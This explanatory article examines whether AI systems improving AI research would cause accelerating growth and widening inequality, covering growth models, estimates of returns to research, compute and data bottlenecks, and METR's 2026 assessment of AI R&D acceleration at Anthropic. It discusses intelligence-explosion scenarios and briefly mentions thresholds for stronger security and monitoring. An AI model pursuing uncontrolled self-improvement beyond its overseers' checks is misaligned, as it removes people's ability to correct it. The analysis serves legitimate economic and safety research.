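# Whether AI self-improvement would produce sustained exponential growth and widening inequality

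## What exactly is the claim about AI, growth and inequality?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to developing their own successors. Some economists and AI researchers argue that this process would make whole economies grow much faster, and that most of the new income would go to the small number of people who own or build the technology. The argument combines three forecasts, about AI progress, economic growth and the distribution of income. People who accept one of them often accept the others too, although they don't have to.

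### Where the idea came from

The central idea comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then one with that of a baby Newton for a little more money. They would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the best-known version of the argument. A machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design machines better than itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would unquestionably follow. But if each design problem is much harder than the last, the gains shrink from one machine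 to the next, so the conclusion also depends on how quickly the problems get harder.

Growth theorists, the economists who study why output per person rises over decades, took up the idea much later. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago. They could then use history as a check, since the spinning jenny, the steam engine and the computer chip did not make growth explode. They explained this with an observation the economist William Baumol made in 1967. When some industries become very productive, their products get cheap and their share of the economy shrinks, while industries that improve slowly take up a growing share. Even so, Aghion, Jones and Jones found conditions under which AI would make growth explode.

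The inequality half of the claim has a separate origin. Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (published in French in 2013) argued that wealth tends to concentrate when its owners earn a higher return than the rate at which the economy grows. Slow growth strengthens this effect, so the argument does not fit easily with a forecast of very fast growth. The AI version also requires machines to replace workers so easily that owners' income grows faster than wages. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what growth models imply if AI can do essentially all work. They say that machines do not replace labor that easily today, but that AI may eventually prove Piketty's concern right.

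### A chain of four links

Put together, the claim runs as follows:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. Faster AI progress raises economic growth.
3. People and firms adopt AI quickly.
4. The gains go to few.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay in January 2026 that contains much of this chain. Lockwood's collection of passages, *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, includes an estimate that AI may be one or two years away from building its next generation autonomously. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, reports that Amodei also considers sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year plausible. Fortune (2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei imagines enormous total wealth alongside concentrated capital.

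*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) comes closest to stating the claim formally. It models an economy in which an AI industry employs people to produce AI. When AI can replace some of those people, growth no longer levels off, "but at the cost of persistently widening wage inequality". This result covers only part of the claim. Jackson and Kanik set the AI industry's productivity from outside the model and then raise it, so AI helps to produce more AI without making its production more efficient, as the first link requires.

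Each step in the claim can be false while others are true. For example, AI can speed up AI research without causing runaway progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case in which AI systems keep progress speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor and computing power. A one-time doubling of the pace of research would not qualify. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise distinguishes rapid progress from progress that amplifies itself, and allows for either without the other.

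Even if AI improves very fast, economic growth may hardly change. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. According to the summary in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing rapidly but expects them to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. Growth could also rise without rapid AI improvement. In the models that Trammell and Korinek review, machines that can do all the work of producing goods, including more machines, raise growth dramatically even if they never do research.

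Only a handful of laboratories need to use AI for it to speed up AI research, and they are the most eager to adopt it. For AI to raise national output, hospitals, builders and government offices must use it too. If they adopt it much later than the laboratories do, growth would be delayed even as AI kept improving. Inequality could still widen in the meantime, because investors bid up the shares of AI companies on profits they expect years later.

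Even if AI produces rapid growth, inequality can stay the same. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines reproduce themselves, consumption grows rapidly and workers still receive a constant share of income. They set the case aside because it depends on a knife-edge assumption about how consumer goods are made. Taxes are a more robust way to keep growth from widening inequality. Jackson and Kanik show that when AI raises total output, a government can tax the winners and compensate the losers so that every group of workers ends up better off.

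### Three kinds of growth

Growth is exponential when output rises by the same percentage every year. The United States has already sustained this for 150 years, at a stable rate that Jones puts at about 2%, which doubles output about every 35 years. The claim about AI is therefore new only if it means a higher rate or a rising one. Amodei's 10 to 20% is a higher rate, and would double output every four to seven years.

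A one-time rise in output is much weaker than a lasting increase in the growth rate, though the two can look similar at first. If AI makes every worker 10% more productive over a decade, growth runs at about 3% instead of 2% for those ten years and then returns to 2%. The country stays 10% richer than it would have been but grows no faster than before. Economists call this a level effect.

In explosive growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising. If an economy starts at 2% growth and its growth rate doubles whenever its output doubles, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, and the third a little over 6. All the doublings fit into 50 years, so the formula gives infinite output in year 50. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type II explosion. In their Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of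 Intelligence Explosions* that the equation most modellers use makes every faster-than-exponential path reach infinity, while slightly different equations do not. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes infinity would actually be reached. Modellers use such a curve to describe part of the path, before some limit takes over.

The table follows four economies that all start with an output of 100.

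| Path | After 10 years | After 35 years | After 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 2% a year | 122 | 200 | 244 |
| Steady 2%, plus a one-time gain of 10% during the first decade | 134 | 220 | 268 |
| Steady 15% a year | 405 | 13,300 | 53,900 |
| Explosive: 2% at first, with the rate doubling whenever output doubles | 125 | 333 | 1,000 |

"Explosive" describes the shape of a growth path, and an explosive path can be slow for a long time. After ten years, the economy with the one-time gain is ahead of the explosive one, and a statistician with only that decade of data could easily mistake which one was growing explosively. The steady 15% economy stays ahead of the explosive one until the last month of year 50.

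The first link concerns growth in the capability of AI systems, and the second concerns growth in economic output. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows that, even within AI, exponential growth in effective computing power may produce only linear growth in capability. So rapid growth in computing power or capability does not by itself show how fast national income will grow.

History gives some support to both sides. Those who expect steady growth to continue can point to Jones's 150 years of steady growth. Trammell and Korinek answer that world growth clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, so the steady period looks like a recent anomaly over longer horizons, and growth could accelerate again. That is a good reason not to treat 2% growth as fixed, but a weaker reason to expect AI in particular to accelerate it.

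### Some economics in plain words

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If 10% more researchers make 5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose machines become half as expensive relative to workers. With an elasticity of 2, firms use four times as many machines per worker, so their spending on machines doubles relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, they use only about 40% more machines per worker, so their spending on machines falls by about 30% relative to wages. Economists call inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above one and complements when it is below one. Cheaper machines therefore raise machine owners' share of income if machines and workers are substitutes, and lower it if they are complements.

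The labor share is the part of national income that workers receive, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets such as machines, buildings and software. Trammell and Korinek use a capital share of about one-third for today's economy. They also treat labor and capital as complements at present, or at most on the borderline between complements and substitutes.

The same elasticity helps determine which kind of growth AI would bring. Aghion and colleagues consider a single step in which machines take over a larger share of research tasks. If machines and researchers are complements, and ideas get harder to find, the step produces a one-time rise. At an elasticity of exactly one, it raises the growth rate permanently. Above one, growth becomes explosive under fairly general conditions, even without the extra automation. They regard complements as the natural case because,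 if machines could already replace researchers so easily, ordinary investment alone would have made growth explosive.

Finally, research produces technology, with diminishing returns. The standard formula, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, is

growth rate of technology = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ is usually below one, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β captures how strongly each advance makes the next one harder to find. Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, r, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that r is about one-third for the economy as a whole, as Trammell and Korinek report. At that value, each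 doubling of technology requires eight times as many researchers to keep progress at the same percentage rate. Human populations cannot supply that many more researchers for long, but AI might. The argument for acceleration depends mainly on whether AI could do so quickly enough.

### Four kinds of inequality

"The gains go to few" can mean at least four things: pay gaps between workers widen, more of national income goes to capital and less to wages, ownership of assets becomes more concentrated, or average incomes in different countries move further apart. Jackson and Kanik's result is about pay, whereas Amodei's remark is about capital, so evidence for one does little to support the other.

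AI could widen or narrow pay gaps. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, think it could make what most workers know less valuable and what a few know more valuable. It could also let more people with suitable training and AI tools do valuable work in exclusive occupations such as medicine, law and software. They expect some of both. Trammell and Korinek collect studies in which AI widened differences in performance among debaters and among entrepreneurs in developing countries, but narrowed them in coding, customer service and writing.

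Wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. Trammell and Korinek explain that if machines replace workers easily but imperfectly, an enormous stock of machines still makes each hour of human work a little more useful. Wages then rise rapidly, but capital owners' income rises faster, so the labor share approaches zero. If machines replace workers perfectly, wages stagnate. A high capital share concentrates wealth only if few people own the capital. Broad pension holdings or a public wealth fund would spread the profits widely.

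Market power can move two of these measures in opposite directions. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a company with a monopoly on AI charges more for it, so other firms adopt less. Workers who compete with AI lose less pay and workers who build it gain less, so the pay gap is smaller than it would be under competition. Total output is also lower, and part of it goes to the monopolist as profit. If the monopolist is foreign, a country's pay gaps could narrow while a growing part of its income goes abroad.

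## When does a self-improving technology speed up, and when does it slow down?

If AI does speed up AI research, progress may keep accelerating or gradually fade. Better AI adds to the research effort, but each advance makes the next one harder to find.

The research group Forethought gives a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software, so the first doubling takes two months. The same computers can then run two AI systems, which together write two papers a month. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers and lasts three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four AI systems need four and a half months to write, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half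 times as many papers as the last, the second lasts a month and a half and the third a little over a month. Any number of doublings then fits into eight months.

### The condition for acceleration

Software here means everything that improves AI apart from more or better computer chips, such as algorithms, training methods and data. If S is its level and E is the research effort, Charles Jones's research formula becomes

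growth rate of S = θ × E^λ ÷ S^β

where θ is a constant. With E fixed, growth slows as S rises, so steady growth needs ever more effort.

AI can supply that effort. Let AI do a share f of the research tasks, and suppose that software twice as good lets the same computers do twice as much of this work. Suppose also that tasks lie on the borderline between substitutes and complements, so that doubling AI's work multiplies total effort by 2^f. While the number of people and computers stays the same, E then rises in proportion to S^f, and the formula becomes

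growth rate of S = constant × S^(λf − β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λf is greater than β. Since the returns to research r equal λ ÷ β, this happens when f × r is above one. Progress stays exponential if f × r equals one and fades if it is below one. At r = 2, AI has to do more than half of the research for progress to accelerate, and at r = 1.2 it has to do more than 83%. If r is below one, progress does not accelerate even if AI does all of the research.

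The table shows what happens under full automation when the first doubling takes one year and λ equals one.

| Returns to research (r) | Second doubling | Ten doublings | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 6.3 years | Infinite after about 9 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 10 years | Continues at the same pace |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | About 25 years | Keeps slowing |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, and if this continued, the technology would reach infinity in a finite time. Steady exponential growth needs f × r to equal exactly one, so self-improvement alone would produce it only by coincidence. Forethought suggests that governments might still bring it about by holding AI back whenever progress seemed too fast and relaxing the rules whenever it seemed too slow, much as they tightened and loosened lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

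Steady growth is much easier to get when research effort also grows independently of the software's own progress. If the numbers of researchers and computers both rise by the same percentage each year, and f × r is below one, software settles into exponential growth. Self-improvement then multiplies the growth rate by 1 ÷ (1 − f × r). With r = 0.8, software improves about 1.7 times as fast as it would with people alone if AI does half of the research, and about 3.6 times as fast if AI does 90%. So progress can speed up for years while companies automate more of their research, even if f × r never reaches one.

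Progress that eventually slows can also start very fast. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as current systems. Forethought considers a case where such a jump in research effort shortens the first doubling of software progress to one month, but r is only 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

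Real research would depart from the formula well before it reaches infinity in year nine. After seven years, each doubling would take less than three months, and Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model alone can take that long. Ord calls the time one AI system needs to produce its successor the generation time. If it stays fixed, output is finite at every date, however large each improvement is, so the formula's infinity requires a generation time that shrinks toward zero. Forethought thinks training could get much shorter, for example if developers used a 30-fold efficiency gain to train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. But the generation time cannot reach zero, because computing speed is limited.

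### Three elasticities in place of one share

A single share f hides two separate steps, because better software has to make AI more capable and more capable AI has to add to research effort. Tom Cunningham and colleagues separate them in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They find that progress sustains its own acceleration when the product of three elasticities is above one:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

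Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model to the same level. The return to research effort is r, where effort includes computing power. The product of the other two elasticities replaces f. Unlike a share, this product can be larger than one, because better algorithms can make AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous.

When growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. An economist would measure growth in effort by averaging the growth in staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, weighted by what companies spend on each. Cunningham and colleagues did not have those spending shares, so they assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which gives a return of one. They also list estimates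 of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the size of the model and which parts of its development count. If effort triples each year, the lowest and highest estimates give returns of about 0.4 and 2.1, so the choice of estimate could determine whether the technology speeds up or slows down.

The response of research effort to AI capability is the hardest to measure. A company could randomly give some research teams more capable AI than others and compare their progress. Spending offers indirect evidence, because if a company divides its budget well, the share it spends on an input shows how strongly that input raises output. Cunningham and colleagues combine this with older evidence on how well more capable AI can substitute for a larger quantity of AI. They estimate that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organization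 Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, is worth roughly 15 to 30% more computing power for running AI researchers.

The effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability is the easiest to estimate, because Epoch AI has data on many models. Epoch's capability index, the ECI, rises by about 4.5 points when training computing power doubles. If better algorithms are equivalent to more computing power, the ECI rises by the same amount when algorithmic efficiency doubles.

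On these figures, progress keeps itself accelerating if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. A rough estimate in the same paper puts the increase so far at about 9%. The 15% threshold looks hard to reach under the spending argument. If a point is worth only 15 to 30% more AI researchers, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI before one point could raise total effort by 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is probably still small. However, the evidence behind the 15 to 30% is old, and a new study of current models could lower the share required.

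### How large are the returns to research?

No one can yet measure r for fully automated AI research, so researchers look at how much software improved in the past as people put more work into it.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, had their best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They had 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024, and measured effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. The values of λ and β that best fit this record gave an r of 0.83. A common shortcut, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, gives 2.4 for Stockfish, almost three times as much. Cunningham and colleagues use this shortcut for their return to research, so their figure of one could be far off too.

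For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement each. They began with a very wide range of possible values for r and used that rate to narrow it, measuring effort by the number of people who published papers. Some of the rates are crude. The rate for SAT solvers, which are programs that solve logic problems, is based on an experiment that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes. Researchers ran modern solvers on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on modern computers. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems. Erdil and colleagues inferred that the software had improved as fast as the hardware, and so had doubled in efficiency every two years.

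Forethought started from these results and raised the estimate for AI to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures miss new abilities and many improvements made after the main training run. It then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the past gains came while computing power was growing quickly. These adjustments are judgments, and two of them could each double r. A second Forethought note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), cites an estimate of 1.2 by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. It gives a probability of about 50% that better software alone would keep AI progress accelerating if people did nothing to slow it down. Chan and colleagues rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 estimates for three areas of AI research.

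| Estimate | What it covers | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| | Image recognition | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| | Learning by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| | Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Ho and Whitfill, in Chan and colleagues | Three areas of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38 to 3.21 across all three |
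| Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's note | AI software | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Forethought | AI software with fixed hardware | None | 0.5 to 2 |

Most of these ranges extend both above and below one. Chess has by far the best data, and its central estimate is below one. The five fields that Erdil and colleagues studied do not include language models. The estimates are also not fully independent, because Ho worked on two of them, Davidson worked on two others, and several measure effort by the number of authors.

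Chan and colleagues give reasons why the true value could be higher or lower. Better researchers may matter more than extra ones, since many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. In that case, r understates the gain from more capable AI. But the estimates could also be too high, because some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from more computing power. This second point matters more here, because the question is what AI can do for itself when computing power stays fixed.

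Even a reliable estimate of r would show only whether progress accelerates. How fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which is harder to estimate. When effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, we can estimate the ratio of λ to β from the data but learn very little about either one alone. In US productivity statistics, effort and efficiency move so closely together that, by Erdil and colleagues' calculation, 67 years of data are only about as useful as three for estimating λ and β separately.

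Chan and colleagues average the central estimates from the three areas of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. But a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers working at once produce more than twice as much progress, and growth economists usually put λ below one. If λ is one and r stays the same, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months. Progress still accelerates in that case, but the timing depends on λ and is less certain than the precise figures make it look.

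### Limits inside AI research

The rule that f × r must exceed one leaves out several things that research needs, including computing power for experiments. If an AI company had a million automated researchers but a fixed number of computers, most of the researchers might be left waiting for test results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily thinking can replace computing, based on how AI companies divided their research between staff and computers as the relative prices of the two changed. In the basic version of the estimate, thinking and computing were strong substitutes, so acceleration could continue. In another version, which assumed that experiments had to grow along with the leading models, the elasticity of substitution was about zero, meaning that more thinking would achieve almost nothing without more computing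 power.

If the second version is right, full automation helps only briefly, because research effort reaches a ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, and growth slows. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient algorithms do not raise the ceiling by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for training leading models by the same proportion. Whitfill and Wu warn that they had limited data on wages and on computing power for research, so their two results support the importance of the question more than they support either answer.

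There are good reasons to think researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models it had trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment runs and stop unpromising experiments early. But nobody knows whether small experiments would still be informative as models grow, and the answer could easily differ between kinds of research.

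Some algorithms are also worth much more on large computers than on small ones, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues find in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that such algorithms played an important part in past progress. They conclude that limits on computing power could substantially slow the discovery of better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, notes that if progress depends on scale, new algorithms may bring a much larger gain in capability to a company with more computing power, even if no one adds any computers. Such dependence would also weaken the 15% threshold, which assumes that better algorithms and more computing power are interchangeable.

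Cunningham and colleagues take the scale problem seriously but offer another explanation for the same evidence. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because companies kept buying larger ones. If the supply of computers were fixed, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. Self-improvement could still be rapid, but past rates of progress would be a poor guide to its speed.

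Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. Developers have found a partial substitute in subjects like mathematics and coding, where a model can generate many attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. This method suits AI research fairly well, because a program can quickly test whether a change made training faster, but it doesn't suit biology, where many answers come from slow and expensive experiments.

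Finally, people may have to keep doing some of the research. If they must do 10% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can be at most ten times as fast. Doubling the number of AI researchers would then make no difference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore treats research tasks as complements and separates two effects of better AI. Greater efficiency lets the same computers do more of the work that AI can already do. Greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. When human work limits the speed of research, only greater capability helps. Cutting the human share from 10% to 5% raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to 20-fold, and cutting it to 2.5% raises the maximum to 40-fold. Acceleration can continue only as long as AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

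### How an acceleration becomes a spurt

These limits get tighter as software improves, so f × r can start above one and later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Their example is a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each part uses half of the computing power. If AI makes its part ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement brings the total only to 1.98, and it can never reach two. Progress stalls until AI begins to improve the other part too.

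Natural ceilings have a similar effect. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already reach half its maximum speed, they can only get twice as fast. More generally, r has to fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given set of computers allows. Forethought expects that limit to be far above the first AI able to automate AI research. Developers will probably train such a system with far more computation than a human brain uses by adulthood, which suggests that learning could become much more efficient. This is a reason to expect a long spurt, although bottlenecks might still end it sooner.

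A spurt can be large without looking explosive over the whole period. In the earlier example, the first doubling takes one year and automation is full. If r is 1.2 for the first five doublings and 0.8 after that, software reaches about 1,000 times its starting level in just under nine years, compared with ten under steady exponential growth. If r stays at 1.2, the formula gives an infinite level of software a few months after that. The paths with falling and constant r are identical for the first four years.

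There is some early evidence of AI running out of easy gains. In a July 2026 study, METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but the agents' progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. The test covers one small model and one kind of research, and more capable agents may get further before they stall. More computing power could also restart a stalled acceleration by allowing larger experiments and models, if AI earns enough to pay for it.

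## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

In the autumn of 2026, outsiders got their first detailed look at how much AI helps the leading companies build AI. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, mainly to find out whether the company's models are improving faster than before. OpenAI published two sets of measurements from its own research teams, mostly of how much research work was finished by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Agents can finish a lot of work without speeding up progress much if the remaining work takes people as long as before.

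### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with a combined effort of roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and AI use.

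The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A straight line on the index already represents exponential growth, so a steeper line means faster exponential growth.

| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
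| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The result depends heavily on which models are counted. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR got a higher number because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace, though Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue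 this from the public models alone.

The drop to 1.4 when METR includes other developers matters more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with the leaders. If Naam is right, 1.4 is a better guide than 1.9 to how much AI research as a whole has sped up.

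METR gives further reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. The index mostly contains tasks that a program can check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much models improved in real use.

Anthropic has set an early warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and has promised stronger security and monitoring by then. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a less certain private version of this assessment, with a central estimate just below two. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied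 a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR's best guess, which it calls substantially uncertain, is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI would account for an increase of roughly 80% of the old pace, and other causes for the remaining 20%. METR also thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

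One alternative explanation is that Anthropic used more computing power. It did, but METR is confident that computing power for training grew no faster than before, so it can't explain a faster pace. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, considers other explanations, such as a hiring spree, a large supply of new data or a research breakthrough. These could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted.

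Training is only one use of computing power, however. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and Anthropic may have expanded those much faster. In a post of November 28, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that any company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computers for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

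software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

and labor includes the work of both people and AI. If labor and research computing both double, progress doubles. Doubling labor alone would raise it by only 46%. Taking the extra computers into account, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

This argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did. One could also credit AI for the extra computers, since Anthropic would have bought fewer if AI had not made its researchers so productive. That is a fair point about Anthropic's past year, but it doesn't show that AI could keep accelerating progress with a fixed number of computers. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who similarly conclude that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.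 Their analysis doesn't determine how much came from AI.

METR probably has better evidence on this than its critics, but cannot show it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of what is missing, including estimates of acceleration in training, how much progress came from computing, data and algorithms, and forecasts for future models. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. Even people who saw the data disagree about what it means.

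Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that a precise account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster too. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

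METR also disclosed that it took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

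### Why employees' own estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees give much larger estimates. In informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, people who used its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of an older model reported about half that. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

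METR (2026) had made similar complaints in May, when it reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that risks from automated research were low. It criticized the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

The best evidence for that last point is a 2025 METR trial. METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI.

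The trial is weak evidence about today's tools, which are far better. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) announced newer data, but METR had trouble repeating the trial because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The measured slowdown is therefore out of date, but the lesson about self-reports probably still holds, since a tool that makes work more pleasant can easily feel faster than it is.

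Measures that companies can count, such as lines of code, can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were adding eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had earlier, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) estimated what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's total output. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and code and other work are on the borderline between substitutes and complements, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI mainly speeds up less important code, METR's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

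All of these figures are based on the assumption that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, but AI may write longer code for the same purpose. If it uses twice as many lines, a fourfold increase in code is only a twofold gain in output.

Software progress speeds up by less than researchers' output does, because research also depends on computers for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, 2.8 times as much labor makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast if those computers stay the same, and a 12-fold gain makes it 3.9 times as fast. The higher figure can be consistent with METR's estimate of a twofold speedup, because METR measured total progress, part of which comes from larger training runs that did not speed up. If half of the progress came from software before the acceleration, total progress would be about 2.5 times as fast after a 12-fold gain in labor and 1.6 times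 as fast after a fourfold gain. Both figures are within METR's range, so the polls could overstate the gain in labor by a factor of three and still be consistent with the benchmark scores.

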